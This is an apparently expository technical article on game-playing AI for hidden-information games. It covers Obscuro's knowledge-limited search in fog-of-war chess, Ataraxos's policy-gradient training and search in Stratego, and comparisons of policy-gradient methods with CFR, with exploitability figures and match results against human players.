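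Such chains form from the first move. Black cannot see any of White's 20 possible first moves, so after one move White's list has one position and Black's has 20. Zhang and Sandholm found a chain of nine steps connecting two very different positions that can arise after two moves by each side. A search based on common knowledge would have to include both positions.

### Keeping only the nearest positions

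Knowledge-limited subgame solving shortens these chains. In the number game, player 1's information set contains 50 and 51. The method adds 49 and 52, the numbers that player 2 might also consider possible in either case, and drops everything else. Player 1 knows that player 2 has already ruled out the dropped numbers.

The extra positions matter because the opponent may consider them possible. In one of Obscuro's games against itself, White knew the exact position and captured a defended piece with a bishop. Black could not safely recapture, because White's queen might have been guarding the bishop from a square Black could not see. The queen was actually elsewhere, and to find this bluff, the search has to include positions that White has ruled out but Black has not.

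In the original version, which Zhang and Sandholm call KLSS, the program freezes its strategy to the blueprint at these extra positions and changes it only at its own information set. The opponent's strategy can change everywhere in the subgame. Freezing made the linear programs in their 2021 chess program smaller, because the frozen positions affected only the opponent's payoffs.

Obscuro uses KLUSS, an unfrozen version that optimises both players' strategies throughout the subgame. Obscuro's blueprint is the strategy from its previous search, which can be poor deep in the tree, so freezing it would preserve bad play. Obscuro can also keep extending the extra positions from one move to the next, which lets it find longer bluffs.

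### When knowledge-limited solving is safe

Solving at every information set can make a strategy much worse. Suppose a referee tells player 1 a number from 1 to 100 and tells player 2 nothing. Both then choose heads or tails. Player 2 wins a point from player 1 if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The number has no effect on the payoffs.

Player 1's blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time, whatever the number, so its exploitability is only 0.04 points. If the number is 37, the frozen version treats player 1's strategy for the other 99 numbers as fixed. Always choosing tails with 37 lowers the overall frequency of heads to 51.5%, which is an improvement. But the program does the same with every other number, so it always chooses tails, and player 2 can win every round.

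Zhang and Sandholm proved that the frozen version is safe if the program restricts where it searches. If the blueprint is within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium, the new strategy is too, provided that:

- no opponent information set contains histories from two of the information sets searched
- whenever the program searches at a decision, it also searches at all its own earlier decisions on the way there.

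In the last example, the program could search with only one of the 100 numbers. In the game with overlapping pairs, player 1 could search with every second pair, because player 2 can confuse only neighbouring ones. The program can randomly choose in advance where to search, but it must play the blueprint everywhere else.

Another safe option is to save each solution in the blueprint and use it only in later games. If the blueprint is already an exact equilibrium, searching everywhere also gives a strategy that loses nothing to any opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. Other opponents may still be able to exploit it.

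The unfrozen version avoids the mistake in the heads-or-tails example because player 2 cannot tell the 100 numbers apart, so the subgame includes them all. But it has no general guarantee either, because when Obscuro plans its play at the extra positions, it may count on a strategy it would not choose if it were really there.

Zhang and Sandholm measured the frozen version's exploitability in small games with payoffs from −1 to 1. They deliberately weakened the blueprints by requiring at least a quarter of the probability at each decision to be spread evenly over all actions, then searched at every information set.

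| Game | Blueprint | After search |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Four-card Goofspiel, random order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Liar's dice, five-sided dice | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Dark hex, two-by-two board | 0.0683 | 0.0625 |
| Overlapping pairs, 1 to 100 | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

Results got worse only in the overlapping-pairs game, which the researchers built for the purpose. But most of the other games have such short chains of beliefs that they are weak evidence about chess. Four steps cover everything consistent with common knowledge in all of them except dark hex, which needs 13.

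*Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) modified the frozen version and proved that the result is safe. In medium-sized poker games, it was orders of magnitude faster than common-knowledge solving. Zhang and Sandholm did not use it in Obscuro because it requires the new strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint against every opponent strategy, which keeps the program close to a blueprint that may be poor. The method also drops the extra positions needed for long bluffs.

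### How Obscuro chooses a move

Obscuro has no precomputed strategy. On each turn, it follows these steps:

1. Update the list of possible positions by trying every move the opponent could have made and removing those that contradict what it now sees.
2. Take the tree from the previous search and keep the part within the knowledge limit. If this contains fewer than 256 of the positions on the list, add others at random to reach 256, or use the whole list if it is shorter.
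3. Build a resolving gadget and a max-margin gadget on top of the same tree.
4. Run predictive CFR+ on the tree while other processor threads add new nodes.
5. When time runs out, stop adding nodes, run CFR a little longer and pick a move.

For positions added at random, Obscuro assumes that the opponent knows exactly where every piece is. The opponent's information set then contains a single position, so the tree stays small. The assumption is pessimistic, but Obscuro makes it only for these positions and models what the opponent doesn't know in the rest of the tree.

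Obscuro grows the tree with a variant of growing-tree CFR. In each simulation, one player explores while the other follows their current strategy. The players swap roles after each simulation. Half the time, the exploring player picks at random among the moves in their current strategy, and the other half they use PUCT, as Student of Games does.

A position that neither player's strategy reaches may therefore never enter the tree. As with ReBeL's one-sided exploration in training, leaving it out doesn't affect either player's best strategy. Zhang and Sandholm proved that the average strategies still converge to equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, given unlimited time. The proof applies only to the tree being searched, so it doesn't rule out errors caused by the knowledge limit.

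When the search reaches a leaf, Obscuro adds every position reachable in one move and evaluates them with Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess engine. The first time it expands a position in an information set, it starts CFR there with the move Stockfish rates highest. Starting with random play would make the estimated value drop suddenly, especially when only one move is good.

### Choosing the gadget and the move

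Obscuro starts its search with values from the previous turn, which may be too optimistic. It may then be unable to hold the opponent to those values in every information set. In that case, max-margin would concentrate on the worst set, while resolving works on all the sets where Obscuro falls short. Obscuro therefore uses max-margin only when the opponent would always take the fixed payoff in the resolving gadget, and uses resolving otherwise. It can switch between the two repeatedly during a search.

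The resolving gadget divides half of the weight equally among the opponent's information sets and the other half based on how likely the opponent was to reach each one in the previous search. This weighting resembles the prior that Kubíček and colleagues recommend. Their finding that max-margin can do badly with a poor blueprint may apply to Obscuro, but they have not tested it in fog-of-war chess.

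Obscuro plays from CFR's current strategy instead of the average. When it uses resolving, it always picks the most likely move. When it uses max-margin, it randomises among at most three moves. Each of these except the most likely one must have stayed in the strategy throughout the second half of the search, which excludes moves that appear only briefly as the strategy fluctuates.

Some randomness is essential. If an opponent could predict all of Obscuro's moves, they would in effect be playing ordinary chess while Obscuro still played in the fog. For example, suppose White opens by moving the c-pawn two squares and Black replies by moving the d-pawn two squares. White can now either attack the d-pawn with a knight or move the queen to a4, where it threatens to capture Black's king. Black cannot see the queen, and no reply deals properly with both threats. By usually moving the knight and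 occasionally the queen, White gains almost a pawn on average.

### Results against people and programs

Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the top-rated player. Obscuro scored 85.1% against that program over 1,000 games.

Obscuro then played 117 games against people with ratings from 1450 to 2006 on chess.com. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 because of disconnections, opponents who left early or opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100 and lost three.

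Finally, Obscuro played 20 games against the player ranked first on the site in August 2024, who was rated 2318. It won 16 and lost four. The match took two days, so the human could study the first ten games overnight. The result is statistically significant ($p=0.012$), but with so few games, the 95% confidence interval for Obscuro's expected score runs from about 56% to 94%.

In the human matches, each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move, and Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor. In tests, Obscuro searched for five seconds per move, excluding the time needed to list the possible positions. Its search tree averaged 1.07 million nodes and 14,404 information sets, and Obscuro looked an average of 10.7 moves ahead, counting both players' moves.

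### What each part contributes

Zhang and Sandholm played Obscuro against versions with one feature changed, again with five seconds of search per move.

| Change to the opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple evaluation instead of Stockfish | 1,000 | 81.9% |
| No limit on randomising | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Frozen strategy at the extra positions | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Both players explore when growing the tree | 10,000 | 53.3% |
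| Equal weights in the resolving gadget | 10,000 | 53.3% |

With the last four changes made together, the program still scored 72.6% against the 2021 version. Much of Obscuro's advantage therefore comes from replacing the 2021 version's linear programming and tree-growing method with growing-tree CFR.

Limiting randomness improved the match results more than any other search feature, but this doesn't show that the limit makes Obscuro less exploitable. An opponent who knew the program well might be able to exploit its more predictable moves, which the unrestricted version was not designed to do.

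Obscuro also played better with more thinking time, though the gains shrank somewhat. From a sixteenth of a second up to half a second, each doubling gave a score of 56% to 57% against the version with half the time. From two seconds up to 16, each doubling gave about 52%. More computation may not help every knowledge-limited search. Kubicek and colleagues tested a version that kept only the player's own information set, in other large games and with a different solver, and more computation seemed to make it worse.

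### Why ordinary chess evaluations work

Stockfish gives each position a single value and assumes that both players can see the whole board. Brown and colleagues used Rock-Paper-Scissors+ to show that such values can be useless for choosing a strategy when information is hidden. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that using them has no theoretical justification, but give two reasons why it works in fog-of-war chess.

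The first is that the value depends mostly on which pieces each side has left. Both players generally know which pieces remain, because they see what they capture and lose. An extra queen is a large advantage whatever the players believe about each other's positions. Hidden information also tends to be short-lived, since a piece that is hidden now may be visible a move later.

The other reason is search depth. A deeper search includes more of the opponent's possible replies, much as Modicum does by letting the opponent choose among several strategies at the depth limit. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, searching one move further would include player 2's reply and remove the problem. Obscuro can likewise find a bluff that takes place within its search tree, even though Stockfish's evaluations don't account for bluffing.

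The test with a simple evaluation supports both explanations. That evaluation counts only material and the number of squares each player can see. Obscuro was much weaker with it, which shows that accurate chess knowledge matters a great deal. But it still scored 55% against the 2021 version, which used Stockfish 13, so good search can make up for a crude evaluation.

Ordinary chess evaluations are wrong in some fog-of-war endgames. A king and rook can force a win against a lone king in ordinary chess, but Gehnen and Stannat (2026) proved in *Endgames in Fog of War Chess* that the same pieces cannot guarantee a win in fog-of-war chess. A king and queen can, as can a king and two rooks. Even two lone kings are not always a draw, because a king trapped at the edge of the board may have to guess which square is safe. Zhang and Sandholm suggest training an evaluation function for hidden information,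 or letting players choose among several strategies at the leaves.

### Exploitability

Nobody has measured exploitability in fog-of-war chess at full size. Obscuro has no complete strategy to test, because it works out each move from its previous search and a new random sample of positions. Zhang and Sandholm found that the Nash gap of its current strategies within the search tree was typically equivalent to about half a pawn. They took Stockfish's values as correct and ignored everything outside the tree, so the figure shows only how well CFR solved the smaller game.

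In 10,000 games against itself, Obscuro played ten that lasted six moves or fewer per side. All ten ended with a queen capturing an undefended king along the same diagonals. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these quick losses are probably consistent with optimal play, because a player who bluffs must sometimes get caught.

Obscuro still has to store every position that fits its own observations. This is practical in fog-of-war chess because both players constantly try to gain information, which usually keeps the list short. In games where one player's list is too long to store, the program would need another way to generate possible positions.

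## Ataraxos: superhuman Stratego by policy gradients instead of CFR

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a ten-by-ten board, then tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their pieces, and the lower-ranking piece usually leaves the board. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to beat a top human player at the full game. Ataraxos doesn't use CFR, and it never lists the possible positions, which even Obscuro has to do.

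Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) gives the game $10^{535}$ possible states, compared with $10^{164}$ for no-limit hold'em. The hidden information is also on a different scale. Allowing for identical pieces, such as the eight scouts and six bombs, each player can arrange their army in

$$\frac{40!}{2!\,3!\,(4!)^3\,5!\,6!\,8!}\approx1.4\times10^{33}$$

ways, whereas a hold'em player has one of 1,326 hands. Much of this information stays hidden for a long time, because an ordinary one-square move shows only that a piece is not a bomb or the flag. Games are long too. Ataraxos's training games averaged about 1,300 moves, counting both players.

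### Where CFR and subgame solving break down

Monte Carlo CFR avoids visiting the whole tree, but neither of its main sampling methods is practical for games this long. External sampling tries every action at each of one player's decisions. With 20 legal moves per turn, ten of that player's turns already give $10^{13}$ branches.

Outcome sampling plays out a single game, but it has to divide the payoff by the probability of the player's own choices leading up to a decision. If a player has chosen between two equally likely moves on 100 earlier turns, this division multiplies the payoff by about $10^{30}$. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that neural networks learn poorly from such noisy values. ESCHER, the neural version of CFR that avoids this division, has to explore with a fixed random strategy, which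 rarely reaches the positions that matter.

Subgame solving fails in Stratego before the first iteration because there are too many hidden possibilities to list. DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games need a probability and a value for every private hand a player could hold, which would mean $1.4\times10^{33}$ entries at the start of a Stratego game. Obscuro's knowledge-limited solving drops most of the positions that only the opponent considers possible, but it still stores every position that fits Obscuro's own observations, and there are also $1.4\times10^{33}$ of those at the start.

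### DeepNash

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) used almost no search and was trained with Regularised Nash Dynamics (RNaD), the self-play method that also produces the blueprint for SePoT. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash ranked third on the Stratego site Gravon. DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games that its designers counted there, but Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left the site by then and that the opponents didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including one to Pim Niemeijer, who later played Ataraxos.

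### Pulling the strategy towards a reference

DeepNash and Ataraxos both learn by policy gradients. A neural network gives a probability for each legal move, and the program plays many games against itself. Training then raises the probability of moves that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. A move's advantage is its value minus the expected value.

In games with hidden information, this simple form of self-play tends to go round in circles, as each side keeps adapting to the other. CFR's current strategies often do the same, and CFR deals with it by averaging them. Regularised policy gradients instead penalise the strategy for moving away from a reference strategy, which researchers call a magnet. In the version known as magnetic mirror descent, the new strategy at a decision is

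$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, $\rho$ is the reference strategy and $\pi_t$ is the current strategy. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term pulls the strategy towards the reference with strength $\alpha$, and the third limits the size of each step.

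The pull stops the cycling but also moves the solution. Take the version of Matching Pennies in which player 1 wins one point if both players choose heads, two if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium each player chooses heads two thirds of the time. If the reference strategy is to choose each side half the time, the updates settle on these strategies instead:

| Strength of the pull, $\alpha$ | Player 1 chooses heads | Player 2 chooses heads | Player 1's exploitability |
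|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 63.8% | 0.188 |
| 0.1 | 64.1% | 68.6% | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 66.4% | 66.9% | 0.002 |

A program can therefore start with a strong pull and gradually weaken it. RNaD instead keeps the strength fixed and periodically resets the reference to the current strategy.

### Similarities to regret minimisation

An action's advantage is the same quantity as its regret in one iteration of CFR, apart from how CFR weights it. The update rules are related too. Solving the formula above gives

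$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\Big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\Big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

With no pull ($\alpha=0$), repeating this update makes each probability grow exponentially with the action's total value so far. This is Hedge, a regret-minimising rule that can replace regret matching in CFR. With a pull, each update also divides the influence of earlier values by $1+\alpha\eta$, much as discounted CFR shrinks old regrets.

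In practice, however, CFR keeps learning about lines that the player currently avoids, whereas policy gradients learn from the positions that come up in self-play, so the strategy must stay random enough to visit the others. But policy gradients don't require dividing by tiny probabilities. The latest strategy is also the one to play, so they don't need the second network that Deep CFR uses to learn an average strategy.

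Policy-gradient methods have weaker convergence guarantees than CFR. Most convergence proofs for regularised methods treat a player's strategy for the whole game as a single object, whereas the programs update each decision separately. Kubicek and colleagues cite a recent proof that covers separate updates. But Fan and Farina (2026) say in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that no general convergence theorem covers the standard policy-gradient methods once a neural network represents the strategy.

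### Training Ataraxos

Ataraxos uses one network to place its 40 pieces, one square at a time, and another to choose moves. They train together, with the placement network supplying the starting positions and both networks learning from the results of the games. For moves, the reference strategy picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. The strength of the pull toward the reference strategy fell from 0.05 to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 rounds of training, and the step size also decreased.

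The results depended heavily on this schedule. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. When they weakened it too slowly, its play stayed underdeveloped.

They also trained the move network on at most a quarter of the moves, choosing those with the largest advantages, positive or negative. This made each round about 2.5 times faster and also led to stronger play, though they could not explain why.

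| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes | 16 H100 graphics processors, then 4 for the belief network |
| Training time | 2 to 3 months | 1 week, then 4 days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | \$3 million to \$4.5 million | under \$8,000 |

DeepNash's training cost is approximate because one of its designers recalled the training time from memory. Ataraxos cost less partly because it used a simulator that runs millions of moves per second on graphics processors, but it also needed only about one thirty-fourth as many games as DeepNash.

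### Guessing the hidden pieces

A third network, the belief network, replaces the list of possible positions. Sokota and colleagues trained it on self-play games, where every piece's identity is known, to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. It predicts these pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can generate complete arrangements in proportion to how likely they are.

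Before each move, Ataraxos follows these steps:

1. Generate about 1,000 arrangements divided by the number of legal moves. With 20 legal moves, that means 50 arrangements.
2. Try every legal move in every arrangement, and let the move network play both sides until 40 moves have passed.
3. Estimate the result at the end of each line, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and average the estimates for each legal move.
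4. Apply one magnetic mirror descent update to the move network's strategy at this decision only, then pick a move at random from the result.

The last step comes from the update-equivalence framework, which treats search as one more training update. If these updates improve the strategy in self-play, the same update should help during a game. It can be larger there because the value estimates are better and the change doesn't affect any other position. The update requires only the values of the program's own moves, so the program never has to solve a subgame.

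Suppose the move network and the reference strategy each give two moves a probability of 50%, and the search finds that one is worth 0.02 more, or one percentage point in winning chances. With Ataraxos's settings, the update raises the better move's probability to 71%. A difference of 0.1 would raise it to 99%.

Limiting the step reduces the harm from errors in the program's estimates. In the earlier Matching Pennies example, where the opponent chose heads 51% of the time, unsafe solving replaced an optimal strategy with always guessing heads. With the limit, the update would stop at 71% heads, raising exploitability from zero to 0.21 points, compared with 0.5 for unsafe solving.

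Sokota and colleagues measured what each part of the search adds, using Elo ratings from games against a fixed opponent.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2,218 |
| Search with hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent played at random | 1.07 | 2,148 |
| Search without the pull towards the reference | 1.26 | 2,174 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the network's strategy | 1.26 | 1,733 |

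The full search gains 123 points, or an expected score of about 67% against the network alone. Without the penalty for leaving the network's strategy, the program plays far worse with search than without it. Sokota and colleagues think the search then relies on quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

### Results against people

Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks in 2025. He received \$1,000 plus \$100 per win and \$50 per draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If the games had been independent and the players equally strong, Ataraxos would have had a chance of about 0.00026 of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games.

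The games were not really independent, because Niemeijer could prepare between them. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, so he could keep using any weakness he found. This makes the result more impressive than the same score against an unprepared opponent. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against volunteers.

Ataraxos has never played DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues offered to build whatever a match required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. Ataraxos has the better championship results, though the two programs faced different opponents in different years.

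Nobody knows Ataraxos's exploitability either. Calculating an exact best response would require searching a game with $10^{535}$ states. Niemeijer didn't find a winning approach in 20 games, which shows that any large weaknesses are hard for a person to find, but they may still exist. Earlier poker programs did well in matches and still lost several big blinds a hand to local best response.

### Other games

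The same approach worked in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per player. Without search, the program won a 50-game series against each of the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. The closest was against Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, which it won 26–21 with three draws. With search, it beat him again, 31–14 with five draws, even though he already knew its style.

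Sokota and colleagues also set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi and beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. CFR's usual guarantee doesn't apply to either game.

Policy gradients have also worked without search in Generals.io, a fast strategy game in which players see only the area near their own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, though these results are again only wins and losses.

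### Training during play

A single update leaves much of the available thinking time unused. Simulating more games makes the values more accurate, but the strategy still changes by only one step. Kubicek and colleagues instead keep training the network from the current position during play, then restore the original network after the game.

To make this safe, they use the resolving gadget, in which the opponent can take a fixed payoff instead of entering the subgame. Earlier programs built the gadget game in full before solving it. Kubicek and colleagues add it to ordinary policy-gradient training, which repeats the following steps:

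1. Generate a possible current position with a belief network, which produces a sequence of moves that leads there.
2. Play the game out from that position and estimate what the opponent earns.
3. Compare this with the fixed payoff, and train a small temporary network to choose between stopping and playing on for the opponent.
4. Train the main network on the game, scaling the update by the probability that the opponent plays on.

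The gadget requires the belief network to leave out how likely the opponent's own earlier choices were, so the network's training corrects for those probabilities. The network also keeps learning as the strategy changes. Max-margin solving would be harder to add in this way, because the opponent would have to choose among all their information sets, and in a large game the program doesn't know how many there are.

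The fixed payoffs estimate what the opponent earns if both players follow the blueprint, rather than true best-response values. The gadget's guarantee therefore holds only approximately, as in Libratus.

### A bound from a fixed reference strategy

Kubicek and colleagues also show that a fixed reference gives some protection without a gadget. Suppose the blueprint serves as the reference, its Nash gap is $\varepsilon$, the pull has strength $\eta$ and no payoff is larger than $R$. If the program solves the whole game with this pull, the Nash gap of the solution is at most

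$$\varepsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}.$$

If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the strategy cannot get worse. CFR doesn't guarantee this in an unsafe subgame. In Matching Pennies, for example, it may return "always guess heads" even when the opponent chooses heads exactly half the time. With a fixed reference, the program keeps its blueprint in this case, because any change would incur a penalty without improving its expected payoff. Suppose instead that the opponent chooses heads 51% of the time and $\eta=0.2$, the value used in the experiments. The program then guesses heads 52.5% of the time, and its exploitability is only 0.025 points.

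The bound is loose. With payoffs of at most 1, a blueprint with a Nash gap of 0.001 could end up with a gap as high as 0.14. When the program uses the method in a subgame, the bound covers only that subgame, and exploitability in the full game can rise further.

### Exploitability and match results

Kubicek and colleagues measured exploitability in five-card Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Battleship on a two-by-two board. For each game they took blueprints from the beginning, middle and end of an RNaD training run, then trained for 2, 5 or 10 seconds at every decision. All the methods, including the single update that Ataraxos uses, improved the highly exploitable blueprints, and the resolving gadget improved them most.

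The gadget seemed to make exploitability slightly worse with the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, even with more time. Kubicek and colleagues suspect that training stopped before it reached an equilibrium and that errors from earlier subgames added up. The belief network, the fixed payoffs and the sampled games also add noise, and a strategy already close to optimal has little room to improve.

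In larger games, each method played against blueprints from separate training runs, which received the same extra time to train from the start of the game. Training during play won more than 80% of games in Battleship. The single update gained much less there and came last in all the large games tested. Unsafe solving with a fixed reference often did better than the gadget.

These tests show that a program can gain from more than one update, but not that Ataraxos would. Kubicek and colleagues modified the single-update method to use the allotted time, and they didn't test any method on Stratego.

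### Policy gradients against CFR

Researchers long regarded plain policy gradients as unsuitable for games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues questioned this for two reasons. In 2023, magnetic mirror descent had performed about as well as CFR on games small enough to store in tables. Standard methods such as PPO, which is widely used for single-player problems, also share its main ingredients: they raise expected payoff, reward randomness and limit the size of each step. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had tuned these methods badly, in particular by rewarding randomness too little.

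They wrote programs to compute exact exploitability in five games with millions of information sets, including liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player and versions of noughts and crosses and Hex with hidden moves. They then trained seven algorithms in a total of 7,000 runs. Three were general policy-gradient methods: PPO, a variant called PPG and magnetic mirror descent. None of the other four, specialised methods that included ESCHER and RNaD, outperformed these three.

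This is strong evidence about neural networks that learn only by playing, but narrower evidence about CFR. ESCHER was the only CFR-based method of the seven. The comparison left out programs that search during play, such as ReBeL, and the newer neural versions of CFR by Xu and colleagues. The games are also small enough for ordinary CFR to store a regret for every action, so finding a precise solution would not require a neural network.

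Policy gradients have since improved further. Fan and Farina identified a source of noise in the usual way of estimating advantages. Suppose player 1 wins a point in Matching Pennies if the coins match and loses one if they don't. If player 1 chooses heads and player 2 then picks a side at random without seeing the choice, heads is worth zero on average, but the usual estimate from a single game is +1 or −1. This noise fades in a game such as chess as both players settle on their best moves, but it remains in games with hidden information because good strategies stay random.

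Their method, VRPO, trains a network that sees all the hidden information to estimate the value of every action. VRPO then averages over the actions a player could have taken later in the game, much as AIVAT removes luck from match results. In three of the games that Rudolph and colleagues used, VRPO was at least 15% less exploitable than four other policy-gradient methods and used about 5% more computation. Fan and Farina had tuned those four to do better than in the earlier study. But they did not include a CFR-based method, so the result doesn't measure the gap between policy-gradient methods and CFR.

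No-limit hold'em allows a more direct comparison with the best CFR-based programs, though only through match results. After 63 hours of training on four consumer GPUs, VRPO won 33 ± 19 mbb/g against Slumbot over a million hands, without search or a prepared list of bet sizes. If the ±19 is a standard error, as in the paper's dou dizhu results, the win could be due to chance. ReBeL and Supremus, which use CFR to search during play, had higher win rates against Slumbot, though possibly against different versions of it.
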